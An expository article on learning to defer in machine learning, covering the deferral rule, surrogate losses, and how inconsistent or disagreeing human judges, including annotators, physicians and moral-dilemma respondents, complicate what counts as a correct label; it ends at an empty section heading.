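# Learning to defer when human judges are inconsistent and disagree

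## How learning to defer works and what it takes for granted

Learning to defer means training a machine-learning system to decide, for each case, whether to answer itself or hand the case to a person. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives content moderation as a current example, in which software filters out the posts it can easily recognize as inappropriate and human moderators screen the rest. Hospitals could divide the reading of chest X-rays in the same way.

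The system decides whether to answer or defer by comparing how likely it and the person each are to be right. This comparison requires a target answer for each training case, which designers use to mark both the system and the person right or wrong. Such an answer usually exists for a tumor or a photographed animal. On questions of value, people disagree with one another, and the same person may answer differently a week later, so it is much less clear what the target answer should be.

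### From abstaining to deferring

Learning to defer grew out of older work on machines that could decline to answer. C. K. Chow, who worked on character recognition in the 1950s, described an optimal rule for when to abstain in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). One version of his model, set out in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021), assigns a penalty of 1 to a wrong answer, 0 to a correct answer, and a fixed amount c to abstaining. The expected penalty for giving the answer the system considers most probable is the probability that this answer is wrong, so the system should abstain when that probability exceeds c. Equivalently, as in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), it abstains when no answer has a probability above 1 − c. If c is 0.2, the system needs to be more than 80% sure before it answers.

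Lowering the abstention penalty c produces more abstentions and fewer errors, which is the trade-off in Chow's title. Selective classification, also called selective prediction, is closely related but limits how often the system may abstain instead of penalizing each abstention.

None of this work models what happens after the machine declines a case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, objected that somebody usually has to decide the case anyway, and that this person is better at some cases than at others. They imagined a system for detecting melanoma that performs badly on the non-pigmented kind. Under Chow's rule, it should pass those cases on. But if the doctor who receives them is even worse at non-pigmented melanoma, the system should answer despite its low confidence. Where the doctor is especially good, the system should pass cases on even when its confidence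 is fairly high. They named their approach learning to defer, and proved that abstention is the special case in which the person's expected loss is the same on every case.

### The system loss and the optimal rule

Mozannar and Sontag gave the problem the form that most later work uses. Let x be everything the system can see about a case. Let y be the target answer, one of K possible answers, and let m be the person's answer. The system has two parts: a classifier h, which produces the answer h(x), and a rejector r, which equals 0 when the system keeps the case and 1 when it hands the case over. The system loss is then

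L(h, r) = E[ (1 − r(x)) · 1{h(x) ≠ y} + r(x) · 1{m ≠ y} ]

where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false, and E takes the average over cases and answers. On a kept case only the machine's error counts. On a deferred case only the person's error counts. L is thus the error rate of machine and person working as a pair.

The rule that minimizes L follows in a few steps. Take a single x. If the system keeps the case and answers k, it errs with probability 1 − P(y = k | x), where P(y = k | x) is the probability that k is the target answer given what the system sees. The best it can do is to pick the most probable k, which leaves an error of 1 − max_k P(y = k | x). If it defers, the error is 1 − P(m = y | x), where P(m = y | x) is the probability that the person's answer matches the target answer on cases that look like this one. Since r can take a different value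 for each x, choosing the smaller error at every x also minimizes the average. The system should therefore defer when

P(m = y | x) ≥ max_k P(y = k | x).

This is the deferral rule. (At exact equality either choice does equally well.)

Suppose the machine is 70% sure of its best answer and the person is right on 80% of such cases. Over a hundred such cases, the machine would make 30 errors and the person 20, so the system defers to the person. If the person were right only 65% of the time, the system would use the machine's answer, even though the machine is not very sure of it. If the machine were 95% sure and the person right 97% of the time, the system would defer even though the machine had little doubt. Designers can also add a penalty for using the person's time. In the original case, a penalty equivalent to 0.15 of an error raises the expected loss from deferring from 0.20 to 0.35,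 above the machine's 0.30, so the system uses the machine's answer.

If the machine's probabilities are exactly right and it is 70% sure, a person can be right 80% of the time only by having information about y that x does not contain, such as the result of a test that only the doctor can order. Without such information, P(m = y | x) is a weighted average of the probabilities P(y = k | x), so it cannot exceed the largest of them, which is 70% here. Real classifiers' probabilities are not exactly right, so a person can sometimes be more accurate than the classifier even without extra information.

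### How a surrogate loss makes the rule trainable

The two probabilities in the rule are unknown, so a system has to learn from examples when to defer. It cannot do so by minimizing L directly, because training makes small changes to a model's internal settings in whatever direction reduces the loss, and most small changes leave a count of errors the same while a few make it jump. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) give this as the reason researchers use a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute whose minimum leads to the same decisions.

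Mozannar and Sontag built theirs by treating "defer" as one more possible answer. The model divides a total of 1 among K + 1 options: a share p_k for each answer k, and a share p_defer for handing the case over. The loss on a training case is

−log p_y − 1{m = y} · log p_defer.

The first term raises the share of the target answer on every case. The second raises the share for deferring, but only on cases that the person got right. Because the shares must sum to 1, the two terms compete. Mozannar and Sontag proved that at the minimum each answer's share equals P(y = k | x) divided by 1 + P(m = y | x), and the share for deferring equals P(m = y | x) divided by the same number. In the worked case, with two possible answers, the machine's shares are 0.70/1.80 ≈ 0.39 and 0.30/1.80 ≈ 0.17, and the share for deferring is 0.80/1.80 ≈ 0.44. Deferring has the largest share, so the system defers, as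 the rule requires. Researchers call a surrogate consistent when minimizing it leads to the decisions the rule requires.

The guarantee assumes a model flexible enough to represent any function. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, showed that earlier surrogates can miss a good solution even when a linear classifier and rejector with zero error exist. They also showed that finding a linear pair with low error is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, point to recent evidence that consistent surrogates can still fit their training data poorly. Much of the technical literature since 2020 repairs problems like these, which improves the search for the optimal rule but doesn't change what y means.

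Each training example consists of a case, its correct label, and the person's answer. The surrogate uses the person's answer only to check whether it matches the label, so it records only whether the person was right or wrong on each case. Some of the person's answers can be missing. Mozannar and Sontag tried their method on an image collection with human answers for only a small part of the data. They trained a second model to predict where the person would err and used its predictions to fill in the rest. The combined system reached 96.29% accuracy, against 95.09% for a method that trains separate models of the machine's and the person's reliability and compares them. Every image had a correct label, as does every training record in the setting of Montreuil and colleagues.

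### A steady person and an independent label

The standard formulation makes two separate assumptions. The first is that the person's reliability is fixed, so P(m = y | x) is the same when the system is in use as it was in the training data. The second is that the label y is correct regardless of what the person answers.

A method can drop the assumption that an expert's reliability is fixed and still assume that the correct label is independent of the expert. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) lets a radiologist's accuracy vary over a working day while the correct diagnosis of each image stays the same.

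The early experiments of Madras and colleagues relied on a label that was independent of the decision-maker. One task was to predict whether a criminal defendant would reoffend while on bail. They used a second classifier with some extra information in place of the human decision-maker, and to make it "inconsistent" they flipped its answers 30% of the time for defendants younger than average. The deferring system learned to send it more of the older defendants and fewer of the younger ones. The best such systems were more accurate than either the decision-maker or an ordinary classifier alone. This success with an unreliable partner was possible because the data recorded whether each defendant had reoffended. Flipping a prediction could make it wrong or happen to correct it, but the recorded outcome stayed the same.

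### Where the correct label comes from

In several of the field's common test sets, the labels come from human answers. One is CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories such as cat, ship and truck. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected 511,400 judgments of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images from online workers, about 51 per image, and published them as CIFAR-10H. They observed that in such collections the "true" category is whatever human consensus or the database's creators decided.

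Mozannar and Sontag simulated an average human annotator by drawing one worker's answer at random for each image in CIFAR-10H. This annotator was right 95.22% of the time overall, 91.0% on cats and 97.8% on horses. These figures measure how often one group of people agrees with the labels another group assigned. Newer work, including *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026), still uses CIFAR-10H to test methods on real human answers.

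This does little harm for photographs. There was an animal or a vehicle in front of the camera, and people nearly always agree on what it was. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) finds that the original label captures the spread of human answers well for more than 80% of the test images. A consensus label, a single answer computed from many people's answers and treated as correct, is a good substitute for the true answer here.

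Hate speech is a harder case. The usual test set comes from *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017), for which online workers sorted about 25,000 tweets into hate speech, merely offensive language, and neither. The majority answer became the label, and tweets without a majority got none. According to *HateCheck* (2020), 92% of the tweets had exactly three annotators, so for most of the collection two people were enough to decide what counted as correct. Majorities called 5% of the tweets hate speech, but annotators were unanimous on only 1.3% of all tweets being hate speech, so roughly three in four "hate speech" labels had at least one annotator who disagreed.

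Some of the dissent was surely careless, since Davidson and colleagues found tweets that workers seemed to have skimmed, but some probably was not. The researchers also noticed that workers tended to label racist and homophobic slurs as hateful but sexist ones as only offensive, and warned that such labels reflect people's own biases. A moderator who considers misogynist abuse hate speech would therefore lose accuracy on this test set.

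This problem has not come up in deferral experiments on the tweets, because their annotators are simulated. Mozannar and Sontag's annotator gives the majority's label with a set probability and otherwise guesses at random, and Mou and colleagues also simulated theirs. Neither can hold a considered minority opinion. Taking a majority vote makes sense if there is a truth that the voters perceive imperfectly, an assumption that *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) traces to the theory of voting as a way of recovering facts. That assumption may or may not hold when the question is whether a tweet is hateful.

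### Which patient should get the kidney?

With some questions it is difficult even to say what the fact would be. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, showed participants pairs of hypothetical patients and asked which of the two should have priority when only one kidney is available. They built one of the pairs so that four features favor each patient:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
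|---|---|---|
| Child dependents | 2 | 4 |
| Years of life gained from the transplant | 10 | 15 |
| Years on the waiting list | 9 | 7 |
| Expected weekly work hours afterwards | 40 | 30 |
| Alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis | 1 | 0 |
| Past serious crimes | 0 | 2 |
| Weight | Normal | Underweight |
| Chance of rejecting the kidney | 2% | 1% |

Most of the notation carries over. The table is x, there are two possible answers, and m is the choice of the judge, the person asked the value question. Asking many judges, or one judge many times, would give a good estimate of how often m is A. But y is a problem because no later event supplies it. If A receives the kidney and lives another ten years, that confirms a number in the table but doesn't show whether A should have received it. The judge also doesn't have the doctor's advantage of an extra test, since judge and system read the same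 eight facts.

A developer who needs a label could take one from a survey. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) describes an algorithm that matches donors with patients based on the preferences of online survey participants, whom its developers call "assuredly not representative of society in general." A system could be trained on labels from such a source, but P(m = y | x) would then be the probability that a judge agrees with those participants, and it would take a further argument to show that agreeing with them means being right.

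Some kidney questions are less open than this one. Keswani and colleagues included two comparisons as attention checks, in which one patient would gain no years of life and was certain to reject the organ. They discarded sessions in which a participant chose that patient, which means they treated the other choice as correct. They named no correct answer for the pair in the table, and until someone does, the person's 80% in the worked case has no counterpart here.

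## Disagreement, inconsistency and error as different kinds of variation

Suppose 100 judges compare the two kidney patients, and 60 choose A while 40 choose B. Some of the 40 may hold a considered view that differs from the majority's. Others may have made a mistake, or may have no firm view and would choose A if asked again next week. Still others may have assumed something the table leaves out, such as the patients' ages. A deferral system that records only whether each answer matched the label treats them all alike.

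### The case, the person and the occasion

Survey researchers and psychologists have long modeled an answer as a true value plus an error. Someone who watched three hours of television a day last week may report two hours when first asked and four hours the next time. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, adapt this model to the people who label training data. In their version the true value belongs to the case rather than to the person answering:

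Y_ijt = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

Here Y_ijt is the answer that person i gives to case j on occasion t. The other terms are:

- μ_j, the true answer to the case.
- β_j, the error that the case itself tends to produce in anyone. A careful person might mark the claim "A recent study proves that coffee cures depression" as unverifiable when the correct label is false.
- ρ_i, the person's lasting tendency, which carries over from case to case. Someone without medical training may keep misjudging claims about vitamins.
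- σ_ijt, whatever affects this one answer only, such as fatigue or a slip. (Despite the letter, it is a single deviation and not a standard deviation.)

When the answer is a category, the sum represents the person's propensity to answer correctly, and a standard function converts it into a probability. With the logistic function, each term multiplies the odds of a correct answer. If a case is hard enough to divide the odds by four, someone who is usually 80% correct drops to 50%, but someone who is usually 95% correct drops only to 83%.

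μ_j and β_j both depend only on the case, so people's answers can reveal only the sum of the two. If everyone misreads a case the same way, the result looks like agreement on the truth. For this reason, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) warn in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that agreement between annotators doesn't establish that their labels are valid. Separating the two terms requires knowing the true answer from some other source, and nobody knows it for the kidney pair.

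Chew and colleagues also offer a variant for questions on which people can reasonably disagree. In it, each person has their own true answer, μ_ij = μ_j + δ_ij, where μ_j is the interpretation the population shares and δ_ij is person i's stable departure from it on case j. Two people may consistently disagree about whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive without either being wrong, but each can still err by their own standards. Someone who considers sarcasm offensive but regularly fails to notice it has a lasting tendency to err (ρ_i), while someone who misreads a single comment makes a momentary error (σ_ijt). In these terms, a judge's stable view is μ_ij, and a lapse is a σ_ijt large enough to change the answer.

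### Why one round of answers is not enough

Imagine that two moderators, Ana and Ben, each decide twice whether to remove three comments:

| | Ana, first time | Ben, first time | Ana, second time | Ben, second time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment 1 | Remove | Keep | Remove | Keep |
| Comment 2 | Remove | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Comment 3 | Remove | Keep | Keep | Remove |

In the first round, Ana removed every comment and Ben kept them all, so those answers don't distinguish the comments. The second round suggests a steady disagreement about comment 1. On comment 2, Ana reversed her answer and agreed with Ben. On comment 3, both reversed their answers, so they still disagreed.

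With a single round, each answer contains one δ_ij and one σ_ijt, and no calculation can separate them. Hiring more moderators doesn't help either. Let p_i be the probability that moderator i removes a given comment on any one occasion, and let p̄ and V be the mean and variance of p_i across a large pool of moderators. If occasions are independent, then

- two different moderators agree with probability p̄² + (1 − p̄)², and
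- one moderator repeats an answer with probability p̄² + (1 − p̄)² + 2V.

One round of judgements is enough to estimate only p̄. Suppose half the moderators always remove a comment and half always keep it. Two moderators picked at random agree 50% of the time, and each moderator repeats their own answer 100% of the time. If every moderator instead decides by coin toss, both rates are 50%. The rate of self-agreement minus the rate of agreement with others equals 2V, which measures how much moderators consistently differ from one another.

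Even two rounds are weak evidence about a single comment. If two judges answered by coin toss and disagreed in the first round, both would repeat their answers one time in four, and they would then look like Ana and Ben on comment 1. Averages over many cases are more reliable.

### Asking the same people again

Researchers seldom ask annotators to label the same items twice. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched more than 80,000 computational linguistics publications and found only 56 that reported how often annotators agreed with themselves. They also had 16 online workers label 50 texts for each of four tasks and repeat the work two weeks later. In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) had 22 people judge whether 96 texts were hateful, then judge them again two to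 eight weeks later.

| Task | Two different people agree | The same person repeats the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text hateful? | 64.2% | 74.5% |
| Is it offensive? | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Is it positive, negative or objective? | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Does an expression refer to something? | 76.2% | 80.5% |

Two people disagreed on 35.8% of the hate-speech judgments, and one person asked twice changed their answer on 25.5%. By the formula above, steady differences between people explain only 10.3 points, or a little over a quarter of the disagreement. The share is slightly lower for the other four tasks together. When asked again, people gave the same answer about hatefulness and offensiveness slightly more often than about whether one sentence follows from another, but less often than about whether an expression refers to something.

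The researchers chose the texts for the four tasks because earlier annotators had disagreed about them, which probably lowers the figures in both columns. In the hate-speech study, people saw half of the texts in a different language the second time, either English or German, although they were slightly more consistent on those. Consistency also varied widely between individuals. The most consistent person repeated 91.6% of their answers, while one who had passed every attention check repeated only 20.0%, far fewer than guessing would produce. The majority's answer was the same in both rounds for 88.4% of the texts, so a consensus label can be fairly stable even when individual annotators are inconsistent.

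How stable ratings look also depends on the scale. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had annotators rate pairs of responses on a five-point scale, then rate the same pairs again after a delay. Their ratings moved by 0.21 to 0.33 points on average, which the paper counts as high stability. But if every change was a single point, 21% to 33% of the ratings changed, which is close to the rate in the table.

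People sometimes agree with others more than with their own earlier judgments. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rated 250 texts a second time. Their new scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.678) than either annotator's did with their own earlier scores. Perhaps they had converged on a shared understanding of the task. The formula above assumes that people's tendencies stay the same between rounds, but here they evidently changed.

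Repeated answers can also differ in an orderly way. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled each segment's function in the story, three times, five weeks to ten months apart. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between the runs was 0.47 to 0.73 on where segments began, but only 0.17 to 0.29 on the labels. Shvets had designed the labels, so unfamiliarity can't explain the changes. In two of the myths, the same function often began one step earlier or later than in another run. The study had only one reader, but it suggests that we shouldn't treat every inconsistency as random noise.

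Abercrombie, Dinkar and their co-authors hoped that the two kinds of agreement would reveal why people differ. Disagreement would suggest a subjective question if people repeated their own answers on a retest, and an ambiguous or difficult one if they changed them. To test this, two researchers sorted the texts into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward. They agreed poorly with each other, and their categories did not predict either kind of agreement, so a retest can detect inconsistency without explaining it.

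### Shared or individual truth in the VariErr data

Annotators can also identify errors in their own answers. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. They could choose several labels and explained each one in a sentence. A month or more later, they reviewed everyone's explanations without names, including their own, and marked whether each made sense. *VariErr NLI* counts a label as an error if everyone who gave it rejected their own explanation.

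One pair concerned newspaper inserts that "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece." An annotator marked the sentence "Newspaper preprints can cost as much as $5" as a contradiction because the text gives a price in cents. On review, the annotator rejected their own explanation, so the label counts as an error, even though two of the other three annotators accepted the explanation.

Annotators upheld 88.6% of their own explanations. Agreement on the labels was 0.35 at first, again on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.50 when the researchers removed answers that annotators rejected as their own errors, and to 0.69 when they kept only answers that at least two of the other three annotators accepted. Much of the apparent disagreement was thus error by the annotators' own judgment, but the average sentence pair still had 1.50 different labels after they withdrew their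 errors, down from 1.76. Unlike in a pure retest, annotators read one another's reasoning before judging their own, so answers they abandoned because of a good argument also count as errors.

Chew and colleagues used these reviews to test whether a shared truth or individual truths fit the data better. They modeled the chance that reviewer k accepts what annotator i wrote about case j:

logit P(accept) = α + a_i + b_k + c_j + d_ik

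The logit is the logarithm of the odds, and α is the average level. The other terms describe how acceptable the annotator's work generally is (a_i), how lenient the reviewer is (b_k), how readily reviewers accept answers to this case (c_j), and how well this particular annotator and reviewer understand each other (d_ik). If there is one shared truth and some cases are simply hard, variation between cases should be much larger than the other kinds. If people have individual truths, variation between annotators and between annotator–reviewer pairs should be much larger than variation between cases.

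The estimated variances were 1.16 for reviewers, 0.94 for cases, 0.23 for pairs and 0.02 for annotators. Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truth describes the task better. This is a generous reading of their own criterion, because the variance between cases is nearly four times that of annotators and pairs combined. The largest variance, between reviewers, could simply mean that some people tick "makes sense" more readily than others. The four annotators also form only 16 pairs, including each person reviewing their own work. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that well-matched pairs may share a rule of thumb or the same training, and that their test is evidence for individual truths, not proof.

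In their other two models, the apparent source of error depends on how a correct answer is defined. When an error meant departing from the consensus label, cases varied more (0.55) than annotators (0.09). When an error meant rejecting one's own explanation, annotators varied much more (1.41) than cases (0.00). The answers were the same in both analyses, so this shift came from the choice of target answer. The analysis is less informative about σ_ijt because its two "trials" are two ways of scoring the same answer and don't measure how people vary from one occasion to another.

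The same data offer better evidence of lasting tendencies. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, trained a classifier to recognize which of the four annotators had written a label and its explanation. It was right 57% of the time from a single answer and 96% from 50 answers averaged, compared with 25% by guessing. Some of this accuracy must come from writing style, though, and people with the same views can write differently.

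### Physicians grading medical answers

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) applies a similar analysis to a much larger group. HealthBench is a dataset for evaluating medical AI, in which 186 physicians recorded whether AI responses met particular criteria. Each case pairs one response to one conversation with one criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases.

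Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 2.4% of the variance in these grades to physicians, 15.8% to the criterion, and the remaining 81.8% to a residual they call "case-level." The physicians' share is so small because it covers only consistent strictness or leniency. A physician who is stricter than colleagues about emergencies and more lenient about diet adds to the residual instead.

The residual mixes several kinds of variation, because the model has no separate term for the case and no physician graded the same case twice. The disagreement rate allows a rough split. For a yes-or-no grade, the variance within a case is half the probability that two physicians differ on it. That probability is about 22%, so the variance within cases is about 0.11, or roughly 60% of the total variance of 0.18. The other 40% or so reflects differences between cases that the physicians agreed about, and the criterion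 explains only 15.8 points of it. So around 23 of the residual's 82 points are probably not disagreement. The rest of the residual combines physicians' views of particular cases with variation from one occasion to the next. The variation between occasions could be large, since Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists repeated their own diagnosis on only 53% of biopsies with atypical cells.

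Their most useful finding is that physicians disagreed more when information was missing. In a separate consensus process, physicians had tagged some of the conversations by type of uncertainty. Disagreement was 28.0% where context was missing or the wording was unclear, and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. It was almost the same, 13.4%, where the information was complete but the medicine itself was uncertain, so physicians can evidently agree on how a response should handle an open medical question. However, the tags explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so supplying all the missing information would leave most of it in place.

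### Noise to remove or information to keep

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, proposed the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between people's answers, as opposed to errors such as attention slips. Plank avoids "disagreement" because the word implies that two views cannot both hold. Most researchers still remove the variation by taking a majority vote or dropping cases on which people disagree. Plank argues for keeping the individual answers and training on them.

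A majority vote keeps only one answer even when several are plausible. It discards the views of people who would give a minority answer every time, such as the moderator who considers misogynist abuse hateful and is scored as less accurate for it. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that more than 30% of examples in two collections of human preferences contain disagreement, and that pure error accounts for fewer than 25% of those cases. Treating all disagreement as error would lose the range of values that the collections could otherwise capture. Dropping contested cases also wastes data and can make the trained model worse, according to Plank.

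The best argument for removing variation is that annotators do not stand by all of their own answers. In the VariErr data they rejected more than one in ten of their own explanations, and in the hate-speech retest they reversed a quarter of their answers. A system trained to respect every recorded answer would attribute to some people views they no longer hold or never held. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026), which studies how people interpret the unstated link between two pieces of text, points out that some variation comes from misreading and that nobody has linked the variation in this task to annotators' demographics. The lack of a demographic link is only weak evidence for removing variation, because people of the same age and background can hold different views.

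The two sides disagree less than they appear to, since Plank accepts that errors exist and co-wrote the VariErr study to find them. The dispute is largely about what to assume when a dataset has only one round of answers. On value questions, the majority answer is a poor default because there may be no fact for it to approximate. But a single dissenting answer is a perspective only if the person would give it again with care, and even then it may rest on a consistent misreading. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) sensibly suggests diagnosing the structure of disagreement instead of treating it all alike. For example, some apparent splits are only partial overlaps between several valid answers.

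### Re-ask, ask others or clarify

A deferral system trained in the usual way estimates P(m = y | x) from one answer per case. A value of 70% could mean that every judge matches the label on 70% of occasions, or that 70% of judges always match it and 30% never do. The deferral rule treats these situations alike, but they require different steps after the system hands over the case.

If a judge's answer varies from one occasion to the next, the system can ask the same judge again. Suppose a judge expresses their stable view 80% of the time, independently on each occasion. The majority of three answers then matches that view 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of the time. Asking again doesn't help if the judge has no stable view and in effect tosses a coin. The occasions also have to be far enough apart that the judge doesn't remember the earlier answer, so repeated asking is unsuitable for urgent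 cases. Shorter sessions and breaks, which Chew and colleagues list among the remedies, can prevent some lapses.

If each judge is consistent but the judges disagree with each other, asking the same judge again only produces the same answer. Asking other judges shows how opinion is divided, although it doesn't settle whose answer should count.

When a case is unclear, the system or its designers can supply the missing fact or reword the question. This is worth trying early, because a judge may make the same unstated assumption every time, and other judges may make different ones. The clarified case is a new x, so the system has to compare the machine and the person again.

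Choosing the wrong remedy can also harm the human judges. Harvey and colleagues describe annotation managers who blamed low agreement on the workers and refused to pay many of them, even though disagreement on that scale more likely came from unclear instructions or insufficient data. In that case, replacing the workers would not have solved the problem.

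## How stable one person's moral verdicts are

In the hate-speech retest, where people judged whether a text fitted a category, they changed about a quarter of their answers. Moral psychologists have asked people more directly what someone ought to do, then asked them again a week or more later. Two such studies each found a retest correlation of 0.66, just under the 0.70 that test designers conventionally treat as adequate. The correlation measures something different in each study, and it doesn't mean that people reversed a third of their verdicts in either one.

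### What a retest correlation measures

A retest correlation measures how closely people's first and second answers to a question are related. It is 1 if the second answers preserve the differences between people exactly, and 0 if the first answers don't help predict the second. The same change in everyone's answers doesn't affect it. If every participant moved one point toward "definitely wrong," the correlation would still be 1, even though some had switched sides on the question.

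The correlation also depends on how much people differ from one another to begin with. For yes-or-no answers, the formula for Ana and Ben's moderation decisions gives the exact relationship. If p̄ and V are now the mean and variance of judges' probability of answering "yes," the retest correlation r equals V divided by p̄(1 − p̄), and it follows that

share of reversals = 2p̄(1 − p̄)(1 − r).

Suppose 8% of judges reverse their answer between two occasions. If answers are split evenly, the correlation between the two occasions (r) is 0.84. If 90% of answers are on one side, the same 8% gives an r of 0.56. A psychologist who wants to tell people apart by their answers needs the correlation. For a case deferred to a human judge, the share of reversals is more useful because it estimates how often the decision would have gone the other way on another day.

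### Six dilemmas in three sessions

Much of the evidence comes from sacrificial dilemmas, stories in which someone can save several people only by causing another person's death. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave six such dilemmas to online participants, nearly all British, and repeated the survey 6–8 days later. In Transplant, a surgeon can kill a healthy patient to supply organs to five others. In Shark, a man on a pier can make noises that draw a shark away from five swimmers and toward one. Participants rated each act from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"), with 4 labeled "neither."

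The researchers changed the characters' names between sessions to make the stories harder to recognize. They recruited 461 people, of whom 288 completed both sessions and passed the attention checks. They counted a reversal whenever a rating crossed the midpoint.

| Dilemma | Retest correlation | Changed rating | Reversed, sessions 1–2 | Reversed, sessions 2–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shark | 0.62 | 55% | 16% | 17% |
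| Gas | 0.55 | 56% | 20% | 16% |
| Footbridge | 0.72 | 48% | 10% | 7% |
| Transplant | 0.61 | 30% | 8% | 6% |
| Expedition | 0.66 | 55% | 16% | 15% |
| Baby | 0.74 | 51% | 12% | 10% |
| Overall | 0.66 | 49% | 14% | 12% |

(The first two columns of figures compare sessions 1 and 2.)

About half the ratings changed within a week, but only 14% changed sides. The ratings that changed sides moved 3.56 points on average, more than half the length of the scale, so most reversals were not small movements around the midpoint. Another 11% moved to or from "neither." Transplant had the fewest reversals but the second-lowest correlation, presumably because most participants agreed that the surgeon shouldn't kill the patient.

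The reversals were spread widely among the participants. Of the 288, 46% never reversed a verdict, 33% reversed one and 16% reversed two. If everyone had the same 14% chance of reversing on each dilemma, independently, we would expect these figures to be about 40%, 40% and 16%. The observed figures are close enough that removing a few erratic participants would not have solved the problem.

Changing a verdict is no cause for concern if the person thought of a good reason to change it. Someone persuaded by a reason should usually stay persuaded, so Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited the participants back for a third session, again 6–8 days later, and analyzed the answers of 241 of them. The odds of reversing between the second and third sessions were almost five times as high for participants who had reversed between the first two as for those who had not. One would expect this if a person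 lapsed in the second session and then returned to their usual answer, or if they had no firm view.

Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, had earlier analyzed the same three sessions and found that ratings that shifted between the first two tended to shift back by the third. The regression coefficient linking the two shifts was −0.39. It would be −0.5 if ratings varied randomly around a fixed view, with the same spread in each session, and 0 if every change lasted. By that measure, nearly 80% of the variation in the shifts was temporary.

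Two other tests also gave little evidence that reasons explained the changes. Open-mindedness didn't predict who would reverse a verdict, while enjoyment of thinking and the ability to resist tempting wrong answers predicted it only weakly, and in opposite directions. In the third session, 16% of participants reported changing their mind about at least one dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it. These participants made 17% of all rating changes between the first two sessions and 19% of the reversals, so they changed their ratings about as often as everyone else. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong acknowledge that people often misjudge why they decided something, so these reports are weak evidence in either direction.

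### Single verdicts and averages

Helzer and colleagues had reported a correlation of 0.66 in *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?* (2017), and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong describe their result as a replication. But the two figures measure different things. Helzer's group asked for yes-or-no verdicts on five dilemmas, repeated the questions at least eight days later, and correlated people's averages over all five dilemmas between the two sessions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong correlated the ratings for one dilemma at a time and then averaged the six correlations.

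An average should be more stable than a single verdict because lapses on different dilemmas partly cancel out. How much more stable depends on what the dilemmas have in common. Divide the variation in people's ratings into three shares that add up to 1:

- c, from each person's general tendency across dilemmas, such as a willingness to sacrifice one person for several.
- s, from each person's stable view of the particular dilemma.
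- e, from whatever affects the answer on one occasion only.

A single verdict then has a retest correlation of c + s, and the average of n verdicts has a retest correlation of

(nc + s) / (nc + s + e).

Suppose c is 0.30, s is 0.36 and e is 0.34. One verdict has a correlation of 0.66, the average of six verdicts 0.86, and the average of 32 verdicts 0.97. If people had no general tendency, so that c was 0 and s was 0.66, the correlation would be 0.66 for any number of dilemmas, and averaging would not help.

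The figure of 0.66 is for averages, so if Helzer's participants had any general tendency, their single verdicts were less repeatable than that. The yes-or-no format may be partly responsible, since it hides small differences between people. Two other experiments in the same paper, with 130 and 327 participants, are better evidence that averages are stable. Each person made 32 judgments in eight contexts known to affect how often people endorse sacrificing one person to save more. Participants who were more willing than others to endorse this in one context tended to be more willing in the rest, and their combined judgments were almost perfectly consistent.

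Results for questionnaires are more mixed. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong list retest correlations from 0.44, for an interview used to score people's moral reasoning, to 0.82, for the "purity" scale of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures agreement with general moral statements. The questionnaire's "fairness" scale had a correlation of 0.68 in one sample and 0.46 in another, both after about a month. Combining several answers evidently doesn't guarantee a stable score, and the same instrument can look adequate or poor depending on who fills it in.

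Averaging over many cases can still help a designer learn a judge's general outlook. But when a system defers to a judge on a kidney decision, it needs a verdict on one particular pair of patients. A judge who is consistent on average may still give a different answer about that pair next week.

### The same kidney choices in ten sessions

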